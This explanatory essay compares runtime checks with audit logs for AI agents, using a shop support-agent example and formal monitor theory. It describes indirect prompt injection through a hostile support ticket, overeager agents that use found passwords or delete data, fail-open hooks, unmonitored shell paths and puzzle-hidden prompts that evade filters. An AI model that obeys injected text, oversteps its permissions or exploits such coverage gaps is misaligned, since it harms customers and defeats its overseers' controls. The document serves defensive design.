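# Blocking versus logging: what runtime checks on AI agents can prevent and what audit logs can only record

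## How an agent acts, and where a check or a record can sit

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, calls software tools and acts on what those tools return. Without tools, a model can only produce text, but an agent can edit files, query a database, issue a refund or send an email, so its errors affect systems that other people depend on. Engineers call these live systems "production", as opposed to test copies. An agent with production write access has permission to change or delete the data in them, and agents have already destroyed companies' production data.

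People who run AI agents can guard against harm with checks and records. A check stops an input before the model reads it or an action before it takes effect. A record keeps what the agent read, requested and did, so that people can review it later. A contributor to ISACA, a professional body for IT auditors, wrote in 2026 that most corporate deployments have "instrumentation without intervention", though the article offers no survey to support this. Evaluating any control on an agent means finding out whether it acts before the harm occurs and how well it works.

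### The loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the steps that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, follows. A program around the model, which engineers call the harness, assembles a prompt from the user's message, standing instructions and a list of available tools, then sends it to the model. The model outputs either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request to run an action with stated arguments. If the output is a tool call, the harness runs the action, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model produces an answer with no tool call, which may take hundreds of tool calls.

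The model only writes requests, and ordinary software determines what happens to them. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes the same division in the documentation for its agent toolkit, where the model determines which tools to call and the developer controls whether those calls run. Each tool result becomes part of the next prompt, so the model reads the contents of a web page, a file or a customer's message in the same stream of text as its instructions.

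### A support agent in six steps

Take an online shop with a customer-support agent. The agent can read support tickets, query and update the live customer database, and send email. A member of the support staff asks it to deal with a ticket, and the run goes like this:

1. The employee types "Please resolve ticket 4812." The harness combines this with the shop's standing instructions and the tool descriptions, and sends the prompt to the model.
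2. The model requests the text of ticket 4812. The harness fetches it. A customer writes that she has somehow ended up with two accounts and would like the newer, empty one removed.
3. The model requests a database query for accounts under her email address. Two rows come back: account 311, with six years of orders, and account 907, with none.
4. The model requests the deletion of account 907. The harness passes the command to the database, which runs it and reports one row deleted.
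5. The model requests an email to the customer confirming the change. The mail server sends it.
6. The model produces a message with no tool call: "I removed the duplicate account and told the customer." The loop ends.

Steps 2 and 3 determine what happens next but change nothing themselves, while steps 4 and 5 change things outside the agent. The deletion in step 4 is only a line of text until the harness passes it on. Anyone who wants to prevent the deletion, rather than repair the damage, has to act before the database runs the command.

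There are five places in this run where something can intervene, and the shop can also write a log entry at each of them.

| Place | Steps | What a check can still stop | What a log entry can hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's prompt | 1 | The whole run | Who asked for what, and when |
| A tool's output, before the model reads it | 2 to 5 | Hostile or confidential text on its way into the prompt | The ticket and query results behind the next request |
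| The proposed tool call | 2 to 5 | The deletion or the email | The exact command, and any verdict on it |
| The credential or database that receives the call | 2 to 5 | Any operation outside the credential's permissions | The database's own entry: one row deleted |
| The final answer | 6 | Only the closing message | The agent's account of its work |

Checks at the first two places, called input screening, examine a prompt or a tool's output before the model reads it, and can block or edit it. A check at the third is a tool-call gate, which sits outside the model and allows, denies or holds a proposed call. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a gate that intercepts traffic between the agent and its tools and evaluates each request against written rules, without changes to the agent's code. A gate can hold a call for a person to review. In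 the approval process described in OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, the software records an interruption instead of running the tool, saves the state of the run, and resumes from that state once someone has approved or rejected the call.

A denial does not necessarily end the run. In Anthropic's toolkit, the model receives a rejection message as the tool's result and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. The support agent might do something harmless instead, such as marking account 907 inactive, or it might attempt the same deletion by another route. The second possibility is one reason to use the fourth place in the table as well as the third. If the shop gives the agent a database credential that allows reads and updates but not deletions, the database rejects the delete command whichever route the agent uses.

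A gate can check only the calls that pass through it, which makes coverage a practical problem. OpenAI's *Guardrails* describes tool checks that apply to functions the developer has defined, but several built-in tools, including the one that runs shell commands, bypass them. Bolin notes a similar gap in Codex. Its sandbox, which limits file and network access, covers only the shell tool that Codex itself provides. Tools that users connect through MCP, a common standard for linking outside services to a model, have to enforce their own limits.

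### What the records contain

Observability means collecting data that shows what a system did. In its 2026 guidance on AI systems, Microsoft divides this data into the three traditional kinds, which are logs, metrics and traces. Logs record the identity behind a request, the time, the prompts and responses, and the tools and data sources involved. Metrics measure things such as response time, error counts and the amount of text processed. Traces put the events of one request in order from first prompt to final response, as the six steps above do. An audit log is a narrower record of who or what took which action, when, and with what result.

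The harness can log step 4 before the deletion if it records the proposed call as soon as the call arrives. It can log the result only afterwards. Neither entry stops anything by itself. A person or program has to read the entry and be able to halt the run, and an arrangement that includes such a reader is a check.

### Kinds of control

Security practice has older names for these differences. URM Consulting's *ISO 27001:2022*, which follows an international standard for information security, defines preventive controls as those intended to stop an incident or make it less likely. Detective controls help reveal an incident, and corrective controls resolve one that has occurred. At the shop, a gate that refuses to delete any account with orders is preventive, a nightly report of deleted accounts that somebody reads is detective, and restoring the account from a backup is corrective. The email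 in step 5 can't be reversed in the same way, since the customer may already have read it.

A log by itself is not quite a detective control. Training material from FedVTE, a US government programme for cybersecurity staff, gives log monitoring as its example, which implies that something examines the log. GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025) tells US federal managers to give priority to preventive controls. This is a general rule about fraud, improper payments and information security, and is not based on measurements of AI agents.

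The same rule can serve as either kind. AWS customers can run a policy in a mode that, according to AWS's *GatewayPolicyEngineConfiguration*, logs whether the policy would have allowed or denied each call but does not enforce the decision. Suppose the shop writes a rule against deletions. In the enforcing mode, the rule stops step 4. In the log-only mode, the account is deleted and a trace records that the rule would have denied the call. The log-only mode is for testing rules before enforcing them, and AWS allows enforced and log-only policies to run on the same request.

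A blocking check must return its verdict before the action proceeds, while a non-blocking check runs alongside the action or after it. In OpenAI's agent toolkit, checks on the user's input are non-blocking unless the developer changes a setting. This saves time, but OpenAI warns that the model may already have run tools by the time such a check raises an alarm. For the support agent, a slow check on the employee's message could in principle catch what it was looking for but return its verdict only after step 4. The developer would still have good reason to call it a guardrail. OpenAI advises using blocking checks where the cost or risk of starting the agent is too high, and parallel checks where speed matters more.

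A check fails open if the action goes ahead when the check crashes or times out, and fails closed if the action stops. A broken check that fails closed can halt the whole support desk. The drawback of failing open is harder to see. In the separate guardrail library that OpenAI's *Quickstart* documents, a check that cannot run, for example because its settings name a model that does not exist, reports no violation and the request continues. OpenAI calls this default "Fail-Safe" and the stricter alternative "Fail-Secure", so a reader could easily mistake "Fail-Safe" for the stricter setting.

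Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a comparable default. Its users can attach hooks, small programs that the harness runs at fixed points, such as just before a tool call. A hook blocks the call by exiting with code 2. If it exits with 1, the usual Unix code for failure, and prints no valid decision, it does not block the call. Anthropic warns that on most events a mistyped file path or a crash has the same effect, so a policy hook can let everything through. It offers a setting that makes a failed hook block the action instead. Other permission checks may still catch the call, but an administrator who never tests a hook could be relying on one that blocks nothing.

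### An instruction is a request to the model

The shop might more simply add a line to the agent's standing instructions telling it never to delete an account that has orders. This will probably help. But the line is text in the prompt that influences what the model writes next, and no other part of the system checks the model's output against it, so it doesn't limit the agent the way a gate or a database permission does.

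Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026) says that for something that absolutely must not happen, "an instruction is the wrong tool". Claude follows such a rule most of the time, but may fail to in a long session, in an ambiguous situation, or when a file it reads contains text meant to redirect it. When a conversation approaches the maximum length the model can take in, the harness replaces older messages with a summary, and Anthropic cautions that specific instructions from early on may be lost. A rule in a file that the harness reloads is kept, but it is still an instruction that Claude may fail to follow.

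Describing an agent's limits in its prompt does not enforce them, even when the description is accurate. Bolin explains that Codex puts a message in the prompt about which folders the agent may write to and when it should ask permission. The sandbox enforces the limits, and would do so even if the message were missing.

An enforced check can still make a bad decision. Anthropic notes that some of Claude Code's hooks run fixed code and others use a model to decide. The harness enforces a "deny" from either kind. When a hook uses a model, the binding decision comes from another language model, which can be wrong, and how often such models are wrong has to be measured by experiment.

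### Hostile text and the agent's own mistakes

Harm can enter the support agent's run from two directions, and they call for different checks.

One is indirect prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in content the agent will read, such as a web page or an email, to redirect it. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept and demonstrated it on real products, including Microsoft's Bing Chat, where web page text invisible to the user could steer the model. At the shop, the attacker could be anyone able to file a ticket. The ticket might contain an ordinary complaint followed by a line telling the agent to email the customer list to an outside address. The employee's request is still "Please resolve ticket 4812", so a check on the user's prompt finds nothing wrong. The hostile text arrives with the tool result in step 2, and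 the harm occurs when the harness sends the email.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, traces the weakness to how language models work. A model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, and enforces no boundary between commands and data. A database can keep the two apart, so programmers have a reliable cure for SQL injection, the older attack in which data is treated as a command. David C thinks prompt injection may never be completely fixed, and recommends fixed, non-AI safeguards that limit what the system can do. The article adds that logs can help prevent attacks, because an attacker will probably need several attempts and the failed tool calls on record may expose the attack before it succeeds.

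An audit log is useful only if it records the right things. In an example from Microsoft, a research agent fetches a page with hidden instructions and passes the content to an email agent, which forwards confidential documents to outsiders. Every conventional health metric stays normal because no component has failed.

An agent can also take a dangerous action without an attacker. Anthropic's threat model for Claude Code lists honest mistakes and overeager behaviour alongside prompt injection as reasons this might happen. An overeager agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve, for instance by using a password it came across or deleting something that seemed to be in the way. Anthropic considers this hard to catch because the action looks like reasonable problem-solving.

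Suppose the model makes a small, honest mistake in step 4 of the support run and requests the deletion of every account under the customer's email address. This would delete both accounts, along with six years of orders. Input screening would not catch the mistake, because the employee's request is legitimate and the ticket is truthful. A credential without deletion rights would stop the command, but it would also stop the correct deletion of account 907. A gate could in principle allow the correct deletion and refuse the mistaken one, but it would need to check whether the accounts contain orders, because both commands are valid and come from an authorised agent responding to a genuine request.

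## Theory: what a monitor can prevent and what it can only see

The gate at the end of the support run has to allow one deletion and refuse another, and the shop wants to know whether it will do so every time. Since the 1970s, computer scientists have studied which rules a check can guarantee no matter what the program does. Most of this work predates AI agents, but it assumes almost nothing about the program, so it applies to a language model that requests tool calls as well as to ordinary software. It also makes precise the claim that a log by itself prevents nothing.

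### Rules that a monitor can enforce by halting the system

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) studies monitors that check each step of a running system just before it happens and halt the system if the step would break a rule. Firewalls and most operating-system protections work this way. Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce a rule only if the rule is a safety property, which means that any run that breaks the rule does so within a finite number of steps, after which no continuation can make the run acceptable.

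The proof relies on three limits of the monitor. It observes only one run, so it cannot enforce a rule that compares several. It cannot predict how the run will continue, so it cannot allow a violation that later steps might correct, because the run might end first. It must also act at a definite point, so any violation must be detectable after finitely many steps.

Schneider describes such rules with security automata, simple machines that change state as the monitored system takes steps. One example, which forbids sending a message after reading a file, needs two states. The automaton starts in "no file read" and moves to "file read" when the system reads a file. It then stays in "file read" for every step except a send. That state has no transition for a send, so the monitor halts the system if it tries to send a message.

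Suppose the shop adopts this rule and counts any query of the customer database as a file read and any email as a send. The support run then goes as follows.

| Step | Proposed action | State before the action | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Fetch ticket 4812 | No file read | Allow |
| 3 | Query the customer's accounts | No file read | Allow, and move to "file read" |
| 4 | Delete account 907 | File read | Allow |
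| 5 | Email the customer | File read | Halt |

The rule would stop an agent that was following instructions in a hostile ticket to query the customer list and email it out. It would also block the legitimate confirmation in step 5, and it would not prevent the mistaken deletion of both accounts, since a deletion is neither a read nor a send. The shop could loosen the rule to permit emails that follow a fixed template, and add a second automaton that rejects the deletion of any account with orders. Schneider shows that monitors running together enforce all their rules, so the shop can build its policy one rule at a time.

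A tool-call gate usually returns a denial to the agent and lets the run continue, whereas Schneider's monitor ends the run. This makes little difference to the theory because, as Schneider notes, a monitor that can do either can enforce the same set of rules as one that can only halt.

Access control is a safety property because a single forbidden operation violates it. Once an agent tries to delete account 311 without permission, the run is unacceptable no matter what the agent does next.

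Rules about information flow, by contrast, depend on more than one possible run. Suppose the shop wants its emails to reveal nothing about a customer's past orders. An email breaks this rule if its text would have been different had the orders been different. No monitor that follows a single run can enforce this rule exactly. It can enforce a stricter one, such as no email after a database query, and monitors meant to prevent information flow do this. As the table shows, they also block harmless runs as a result.

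Open-ended availability is unenforceable for another reason. If the rule is that no customer waits forever for a reply, no finite run breaks it, because the reply could still come. Adding a deadline makes the rule a safety property, since a run violates it once the deadline passes without a reply. But Schneider points out that a monitor still cannot enforce a deadline in seconds, because halting the agent does not stop the clock. Halting does work if the deadline is a number of execution steps, because no more steps occur.

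### Actions a monitor can stop and actions it can only observe

The clock example shows that some safety properties cannot be enforced by any monitor. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) works out which ones. It divides a system's actions into controllable ones, which the monitor can prevent, and only-observable ones, which the monitor can detect but not stop. If an only-observable action breaks the rule, the monitor "detects the violation but cannot prevent it".

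A clock produces a "tick" for each unit of time that passes, and a monitor can observe these ticks but not prevent them. The same is true of failures, such as a failed login attempt.

The first rule forbids any login within three time units of a failure. A monitor can enforce this by refusing logins when it observes a failure, counting ticks, and permitting logins again once enough time has passed. It can't control the failure or the clock, but it doesn't need to, because only a login can break the rule.

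The second rule requires a delivery within three time units of every request, unless the system stops in the meantime. A monitor cannot enforce this rule. It has to allow a request followed by three ticks, because the delivery may be about to happen. If a fourth tick comes first, that tick breaks the rule, and the monitor cannot block a tick. Refusing the original request would prevent the violation, but it would also block requests that the system was going to fulfil on time. Basin and colleagues require a monitor to leave compliant runs alone as well as to stop the others.

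Both rules are safety properties in Schneider's sense, and they differ only in which action completes the violation. Basin and colleagues turn this difference into a general test. Roughly, a monitor can enforce a rule if every violation becomes final at a controllable action. A computer must also be able to decide whether a finite run is acceptable, and the empty run, in which nothing has happened yet, must be acceptable. For rules written as finite-state automata, an algorithm can apply the test before the monitor is deployed, although the worst cases require a lot of computation.

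Another of their examples is a rollback rule, which requires the system to undo its previous actions in reverse order after any failure before it continues. A monitor can enforce this rule if it can prevent failures, but not if it can only observe them, because a second failure may occur when the undoing is half finished. A team that relies on rolling back its agent's changes faces the same risk.

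Later work divides actions more finely. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024), on the European data-protection law, distinguishes actions that a monitor can observe, suppress or cause. A monitor that can cause a delivery could meet the three-unit deadline by making the delivery itself.

### What follows when nothing is controllable

A log corresponds to the extreme case in which a monitor can observe every action but prevent none. The definition of enforceability in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* determines what a monitor can enforce in that case. The argument below uses only the paper's first definition, but it is not one of the paper's theorems.

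Let U be the set of runs that could possibly occur, including every opening stretch of each run, and let P be the rule, given as the set of acceptable runs. A monitor is a procedure that accepts or rejects finite runs. The definition imposes four conditions:

- (i) The procedure always reaches an answer when the monitor needs one.
- (ii) If it has accepted a run at every point so far, and the next action is only observable, it accepts the extended run too.
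- (iii) The possible runs that it accepts at every point are exactly the possible runs that P permits.
- (iv) It accepts the empty run, in which nothing has happened yet.

Now suppose that every action is only observable.

1. By (iv), the monitor accepts the empty run.
2. Take any possible run that the monitor has accepted at every point, and add any action that could come next. The action is only observable, so by (ii) the monitor accepts the longer run.
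3. Repeating step 2 from the empty run reaches every finite run in U, so the monitor accepts all of them.
4. An infinite run counts as accepted if the monitor accepts every finite stretch from its start. By step 3, this holds for every infinite run in U.
5. By (iii), P therefore permits every run in U.

When a monitor can't block any action, the only rule it can enforce is the one that permits everything that could happen. It enforces that rule by always accepting. The general test for enforceability gives the same result more directly. Under that test, a violation of an enforceable rule would have to become final at a controllable action, meaning one the monitor can block, or before anything happened. There are no controllable actions here, and the empty run is acceptable by assumption, so no possible run can violate an enforceable rule.

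This is what it means, formally, to say that logging is not prevention. More detailed logs or better analysis would not change the result, because the monitor in the derivation prevents nothing even though it receives every action, makes no mistakes and has unlimited memory.

The result still allows a log to support a check. In the login rule, the monitor could only observe failures, but it used them to determine when to refuse logins. The British advice on logging failed tool calls relies on the same pattern, which works only if whoever reads the log can still stop a later action. The theory leaves out other effects of records, such as deterring people who know that someone will review their actions.

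Computer security had an informal version of this point much earlier. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) discuss "compromise recording", the idea that a reliable record of a breach can take the place of a mechanism that prevents it. In one of their examples, a thief can break into a flimsy filing cabinet with an unbreakable padlock, but will leave visible damage. They also mention a leaked military plan, which shows that knowing about a breach can be enough to avoid harm, since the owners can replace the plan. They write that computer systems rarely used the approach because it is hard to guarantee that anyone will discover the breach, and a clever attacker can undo the damage and alter the record.

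### A late verdict makes an action only observable

Whether an action is controllable depends on both the action and how engineers have connected the monitor. A blocking check makes the deletion in step 4 controllable. A non-blocking check with the same rules may return its verdict too late to stop the deletion, which is then only observable.

Suppose a rule forbids deleting any account that has orders, and an agent has fetched the ticket and queried the accounts. The run is acceptable so far. If the agent's next action is to delete account 311, which has orders, the rule requires rejection. But if the check doesn't delay the deletion, condition (ii) requires acceptance. No monitor can satisfy both requirements, so the rule becomes unenforceable.

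A non-blocking check may still finish before the action it is meant to stop. If the check takes a tenth of a second and the model takes three seconds to request the deletion, the verdict will usually arrive in time. This may be good enough for some purposes, but it isn't a guarantee, because when the check is too slow, the monitor can only observe the deletion. A verdict that arrives after step 4 can still prevent the email in step 5 if the harness checks for alarms before it sends anything.

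Two of the settings described earlier also keep a monitor from blocking calls. In AWS's log-only mode, a policy can only observe calls, and a gate that fails open can no longer block them when it crashes.

### Holding an action back

A monitor that can only allow or block an action must decide when the agent proposes it, but compliance with some rules depends on what the agent does later. Suppose a rule requires that an audit entry eventually follows every deletion. When the agent requests a deletion, the entry doesn't exist yet. If the monitor allows the deletion, the agent might never write the entry. If the monitor blocks it, it also stops agents that would have complied.

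Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, analysed a stronger monitor, the edit automaton, which can suppress an action and insert actions of its own. It can withhold the deletion, let the agent continue as though the deletion had happened, and carry it out only if the agent later requests the audit entry. Databases do something similar with transactions, which group several changes and make them permanent only when the group is complete.

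Ligatti and colleagues proved that edit automata can enforce a wider class of rules, which they call infinite renewal properties. A rule belongs to this class if an endless run satisfies it exactly when the run keeps reaching points where everything so far complies. At each such point, the monitor can release the actions it has withheld. The class includes all safety properties and some other rules, such as the audit rule. It excludes the rule that a program must eventually close every resource it opens. A program that always opens the next resource before closing the last one may eventually close each of them, but at least one is always open, so the monitor would withhold the program's actions forever.

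The extra power depends on the monitor being able to pretend that an action has happened. Ligatti and colleagues give email as a case where this fails, because a monitor cannot get a real reply to a message it has only pretended to send. Actions whose effect depends on timing pose a similar problem. At the shop, the database can hold a deletion in an open transaction and still report one row deleted. The mail server could probably hold the confirmation email for a few minutes, since nothing else in the run depends on a reply, but an agent negotiating with a supplier by email needs its messages to go out.

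Ray (2026) proves a matching result for AI agents in *What Can Be Enforced?*, which considers a gate that must decide on each tool call before an irreversible action takes effect. Apart from the empty rule that permits no run at all, such a gate can enforce exactly those safety properties for which it can tell, with the memory and tests available to it, whether the run so far is acceptable. For example, it can enforce a daily limit on payments to each recipient by keeping a running total. It can't enforce a rule that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation, although an edit automaton could do so by holding the payment. Letting the gate replace a proposed action with a safer one doesn't expand the set of properties it can enforce. Several policy languages for agents build on this body of theory.

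*Kairos* (2026) describes an enforcement system that applies the stronger kind of monitor to agents. It holds an agent's effects in a staging area and validates them when the agent commits. This design has a practical justification as well as a formal one. Whether an action is authorised often depends on where a piece of text came from and what the user intended. A monitor can only estimate these, so if it must decide immediately, it will either refuse legitimate work or release attacks. Holding the effects lets it use more of the run to decide. The monitor must also notify the agent when it refuses a held effect. Otherwise the agent would continue as if the effect had happened, and the shop's customer might receive an email about a deletion that never took place.

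### Every path has to pass through the check

All of these results assume that the monitor receives every relevant action. Saltzer and Schroeder call this requirement complete mediation, which means that a system must check every access to every object for authority, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. A component that does this is a reference monitor. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) traces the concept to a 1972 report by Anderson and applies the requirement to AI agents, adding that mediation is complete only if the agent cannot act except through the monitor. For this purpose, the agent includes the model, the code that drives it and any process that either starts.

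A monitor can't even observe an action on a path it doesn't cover. If the shop's agent deletes an account through an unmonitored shell tool, the gate neither stops the deletion nor records it. The two-state automaton has the same weakness. Schneider warns that it captures the intended rule only if "Send" covers every way of sending a message, including less obvious ones deep in the system. For an agent, requesting a web page can count as sending, since the address can carry customer data.

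Agent developers can find it hard to count the paths from an agent to the system. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes a gate built into an operating system's kernel, and an earlier version of the paper claimed that all 123 paths passed through it. A new count on the running system in July 2026 found 59 paths, 43 of which passed through the gate. The paper withdrew the claim and now asserts complete mediation for only some kinds of call. The correction suggests that claims of full coverage deserve little weight without a list of the paths to support them.

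One response is to move the monitor lower in the system, where actions can take fewer paths. *AgentBouncer* (2026) describes a monitor that intercepts system calls, which are programs' requests to the operating system's kernel, while a tool is running. An agent might make a single tool call to run a script that reads one file and deletes fifty. A gate on tool calls receives only the command that starts the script, while a monitor of system calls can refuse each deletion separately. The drawback, as Schneider pointed out, is that operating-system concepts are coarse terms for writing rules about an application. A low-level monitor can easily tell that a program is contacting the database server, but checking whether account 311 has orders requires a component that understands the shop's data.

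The monitor also needs protection from the agent. Schneider requires that the monitored system cannot alter the automaton's state or rules. An agent with permission to edit the gate's configuration file would violate this requirement. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), a study of agents as operating systems, adds that a rule in the prompt cannot serve as a reference monitor, since untrusted text in the same prompt can override it.

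*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) presents a framework and proves that actions violating its policies cannot execute, explicitly assuming complete mediation and accurate observation of what the agents do. Engineers still have to make sure that both assumptions hold in each deployment.

What a monitor can prevent depends on how its rules are written as well as on its coverage. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend listing what the system permits and refusing everything else. A mistake in that list usually causes a refusal, which somebody notices and reports, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through, and in normal use nobody may notice. For the shop, this favours a short list of operations the agent may perform over a growing list of dangerous commands.

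### Checks that have to interpret text

The automata so far depend on questions with definite answers, such as whether an account has orders or whether a payment exceeds a limit. Other rules depend on what a text means, such as Ray's example of never emailing personal information to an unapproved recipient. A program can compare the recipient with a list, but deciding whether the text contains personal information usually takes a classifier or another language model, and those make mistakes.

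The theory then gives probabilities instead of guarantees. The information available about a proposed action limits how well any judge can trade off missed violations against blocked legitimate calls, and combining judges that use the same information can't beat that limit. The shop can always bring the miss rate to zero by blocking every email, but that blocks the legitimate ones too. If a judge misses a share β of violations and its misses are independent, the chance that at least one of H violations gets through is 1 − (1 − β)^H. With a miss rate of 1 percent and a hundred attempted violations, that chance is about 63 percent.

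Blocking also changes what the agent does next. Ray constructs two systems that behave identically without a gate and have equally accurate judges. After a block, one stops safely and the other proposes another violation. Recordings of ungated runs look the same for both, so testing a judge on stored transcripts may not show how well the gate will work in use.

### A limit on filtering prompts

Input screening depends almost entirely on interpretation, because it has to predict, before the model acts, whether a text will cause harm. Ball, Gluch and colleagues proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) that for some language models no efficient filter can do this. They published a revised version as *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026).

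The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which anyone can create quickly but which take a long time to solve. In the standard construction, the solver starts with a number r, squares it t times in succession, and finds the remainder after dividing by n, the product of two secret primes. If r = 2, t = 10 and n = 77, someone who doesn't know the factors of 77 has to do all ten squarings, keeping only the remainder after division by 77 each time, to get 16. The creator knows that 77 is 7 × 11 and has a shortcut. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 1,024. Dividing 1,024 by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 leaves a remainder of 4, so the creator can compute 2⁴ = 16 instead. Real puzzles use an n too large to factor, and t sets how long the slow route takes.

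To build a hostile prompt, the attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the solution of a puzzle as the key. The attacker then makes the puzzle and the encrypted request look like random bits, and uses those bits to make the random choices in a program that writes innocent prompts, so the result reads like an innocent prompt. The model in the proof recovers the bits from the wording, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter that runs much faster than the model cannot solve the puzzle in time, so it cannot tell the hostile prompt from an innocent one.

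The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, as do one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. It also assumes that the filter is much faster than the model and has no access to the model's weights when it runs. There must be a large variety of innocent prompts, and the filter must accept nearly all of them, since otherwise it could reject everything. Ball and colleagues argue that the speed gap is realistic because companies use small filter models to save time and money. The theorem doesn't cover a filter with as much computing time as the model.

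The theorem shows that such models exist. The model in the proof contains a procedure for recovering and solving hidden puzzles, and the theorem gives no reason to think that the shop's model has anything like it. In the 2025 version, Ball and colleagues concede that their model "may exhibit contrived behavior", but argue that an outside filter should work for any model and that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have led to real attacks. They cite the 2016 theft of more than $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts that had looked like a theoretical edge case. Their argument is a good reason not to treat a fast filter as a guarantee, but it doesn't show how often existing filters miss the attacks that people actually send, which is a question for experiments.

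The theorem also doesn't show that checks on actions fail. Even a well-hidden instruction in a ticket can delete account 311 only if the model sends a deletion request, which the gate receives in plain form. The gate has to check whether the account has orders, but it doesn't need to determine why the model sent the request.

Ball and colleagues have a second theorem, about filtering a model's outputs, which is closer to the case of action checks because it applies even to filters that run for longer than the model. It concerns outputs whose harm is very hard to determine. They note that where harm is easy to recognise, an output filter is trivial to build. The harm in the deletion is easy to recognise. An email is only partly easy to check, since a gate can compare the recipient with an approved list but may have no way to tell whether an ordinary-looking message contains disguised customer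 data. The shop therefore gets a firmer guarantee from limiting who can receive the agent's emails than from trying to judge what they say.

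## Theory: when checking afterwards is enough

A log can't stop the shop's agent from deleting account 311. But if an employee notices within the hour and restores the account and its six years of orders, the shop loses very little, and it doesn't need a gate that sometimes refuses legitimate work. Since the 1990s, some security researchers have argued that many organisations should let people act first and review their actions later. These arguments were about human users, and they depend on conditions that an AI agent only partly meets.

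### Acting first and answering later

Povey (1999), in *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix*, imagines an employee with a deadline who finds that someone has changed the printer's configuration. Only the system administrator, who is away, may edit the configuration file, so an ordinary access control system refuses the edit and the employee misses the deadline. Povey complains that security systems rarely account for the harm caused by refusing access.

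Povey called the alternative "optimistic security" in a companion paper. This approach sorts actions into legitimate, dangerous and questionable ones. The rules allow legitimate actions and forbid dangerous ones, while questionable actions may be reasonable but need privileges the user doesn't normally have. An optimistic system blocks only the dangerous actions. It allows and logs the questionable ones, and an administrator later reverses any that were unreasonable. This assumes that users generally behave well, that questionable actions are rare, and that the administrator can repair the damage.

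Povey's rules enforce the last assumption. Every operation must have a compensating transaction, which is an operation that returns the data to a valid state, and the system refuses to run any operation without one. Each operation must also record its compensating transaction and everything needed to reconstruct the operation in an append-only log. Few audit logs hold this much. The shop's staff can see what they have lost from an entry reading "account 311 deleted at 14:02", but they can restore the account only from an entry that contains the account and its orders.

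Povey built a prototype, tudo, which saved a protected copy of a file before a user changed it. Copies of deleted files took up so much disk space that Povey advised administrators to rely on ordinary backups for those. Permissions were a harder problem. If a user loosens the permissions on the password file, an administrator can tighten them again, but can never be sure what the user did in the meantime. Similarly, if an agent makes a customer database public for ten minutes, nobody can be sure afterwards who read it.

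Povey thought accounting systems should keep strict preventive controls, because the risk of fraud outweighs the convenience of looser ones. Povey thought optimistic control suited collaborative, urgent work such as health care. Dekker develops the medical case in a 2009 doctoral thesis, *Flexible Access Control for Dynamic Collaborative Environments*. A doctor who can't open a patient's record may make a wrong diagnosis, so Dekker would let the doctor read it and justify the access later. According to the thesis, the designers of the Dutch national health record system made a similar choice.

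*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to language-model agents and added the argument that, because code is hard to understand, people can often judge an agent's action more easily from its result than from the proposal. For example, an employee might approve a command that deletes a customer's account, but would know at once that something was wrong on seeing the account missing from the database.

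### Punishment in place of locks

In *Computer Security in the Real World*, Lampson argues that outside computing "security depends more on police than on locks". Most houses are easy to break into, but burglars stay away because they weigh what they could steal against the punishment multiplied by the chance of receiving it. Owners similarly compare the cost of protection with the cost of recovering from a loss multiplied by the chance of that loss.

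Suppose one in every thousand of the support agent's deletions is a mistake, and restoring an account takes $50 of staff time. Mistakes then cost the shop an average of five cents per deletion. If an employee's approval of each deletion costs 25 cents, it is cheaper to let the agent delete accounts without approval and have staff restore the ones it deleted by mistake. But if the shop has no backup and each lost account costs it $5,000, the average rises to $5 per deletion, and approvals are worth paying for as long as the employee catches most of the mistakes.

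In *Retroactive Security*, Lampson (2013) goes further and calls access control a failure. He argues that the financial system is secure mainly because banks can undo almost any transaction. He would keep access control but make it much coarser, and rely more on authentication and auditing. The earlier paper gives two exceptions: recovery does not help with secrecy, and avoiding mistakes matters more in national security, where no police or courts can punish the attacker.

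*A posteriori compliance control* (Etalle and Winsborough, 2007) presents an enforcement scheme based on deterrence. The system releases data only to users who work on auditable systems and face a penalty if an audit finds a violation. Etalle and Winsborough consider this a complement to prevention, partly because preventive controls often can't protect data once it moves to another system.

These proposals draw on four conditions:

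- Someone can undo the act.
- The record identifies the actor.
- Someone reads the record in time.
- The prospect of a sanction changes how the actor behaves.

These conditions need not all hold at once. Restoring a backup repairs an honest mistake even if nobody can punish the actor, and deterrence can protect a secret even if nobody could take it back after a leak.

### Who answers for an agent's actions

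An auditor could use Dekker's audit procedure to trace an agent's action to a person. In the thesis, Alice gives Bob permission to read a document, and Bob reads it. If an auditor later asks about this, Bob supplies a computer-checkable proof that Alice's permission covered the reading. The auditor can then ask Alice to justify giving the permission. At the shop, an auditor could go from the deletion to the employee who asked the agent to resolve the ticket, and then to whoever gave the agent its database credential. This works only if the log records on whose behalf the agent acted.

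A hostile ticket breaks the chain because it leads to an outsider who may have used a false name. Dekker limits the method to closed settings, such as a hospital or a consultancy, where auditors can observe the critical actions and users cannot leave until they have accounted for their own. Ordinary access control still has to keep outsiders out. An agent that reads customers' messages weakens this barrier, because an outsider's text can direct a program that holds an insider's credential.

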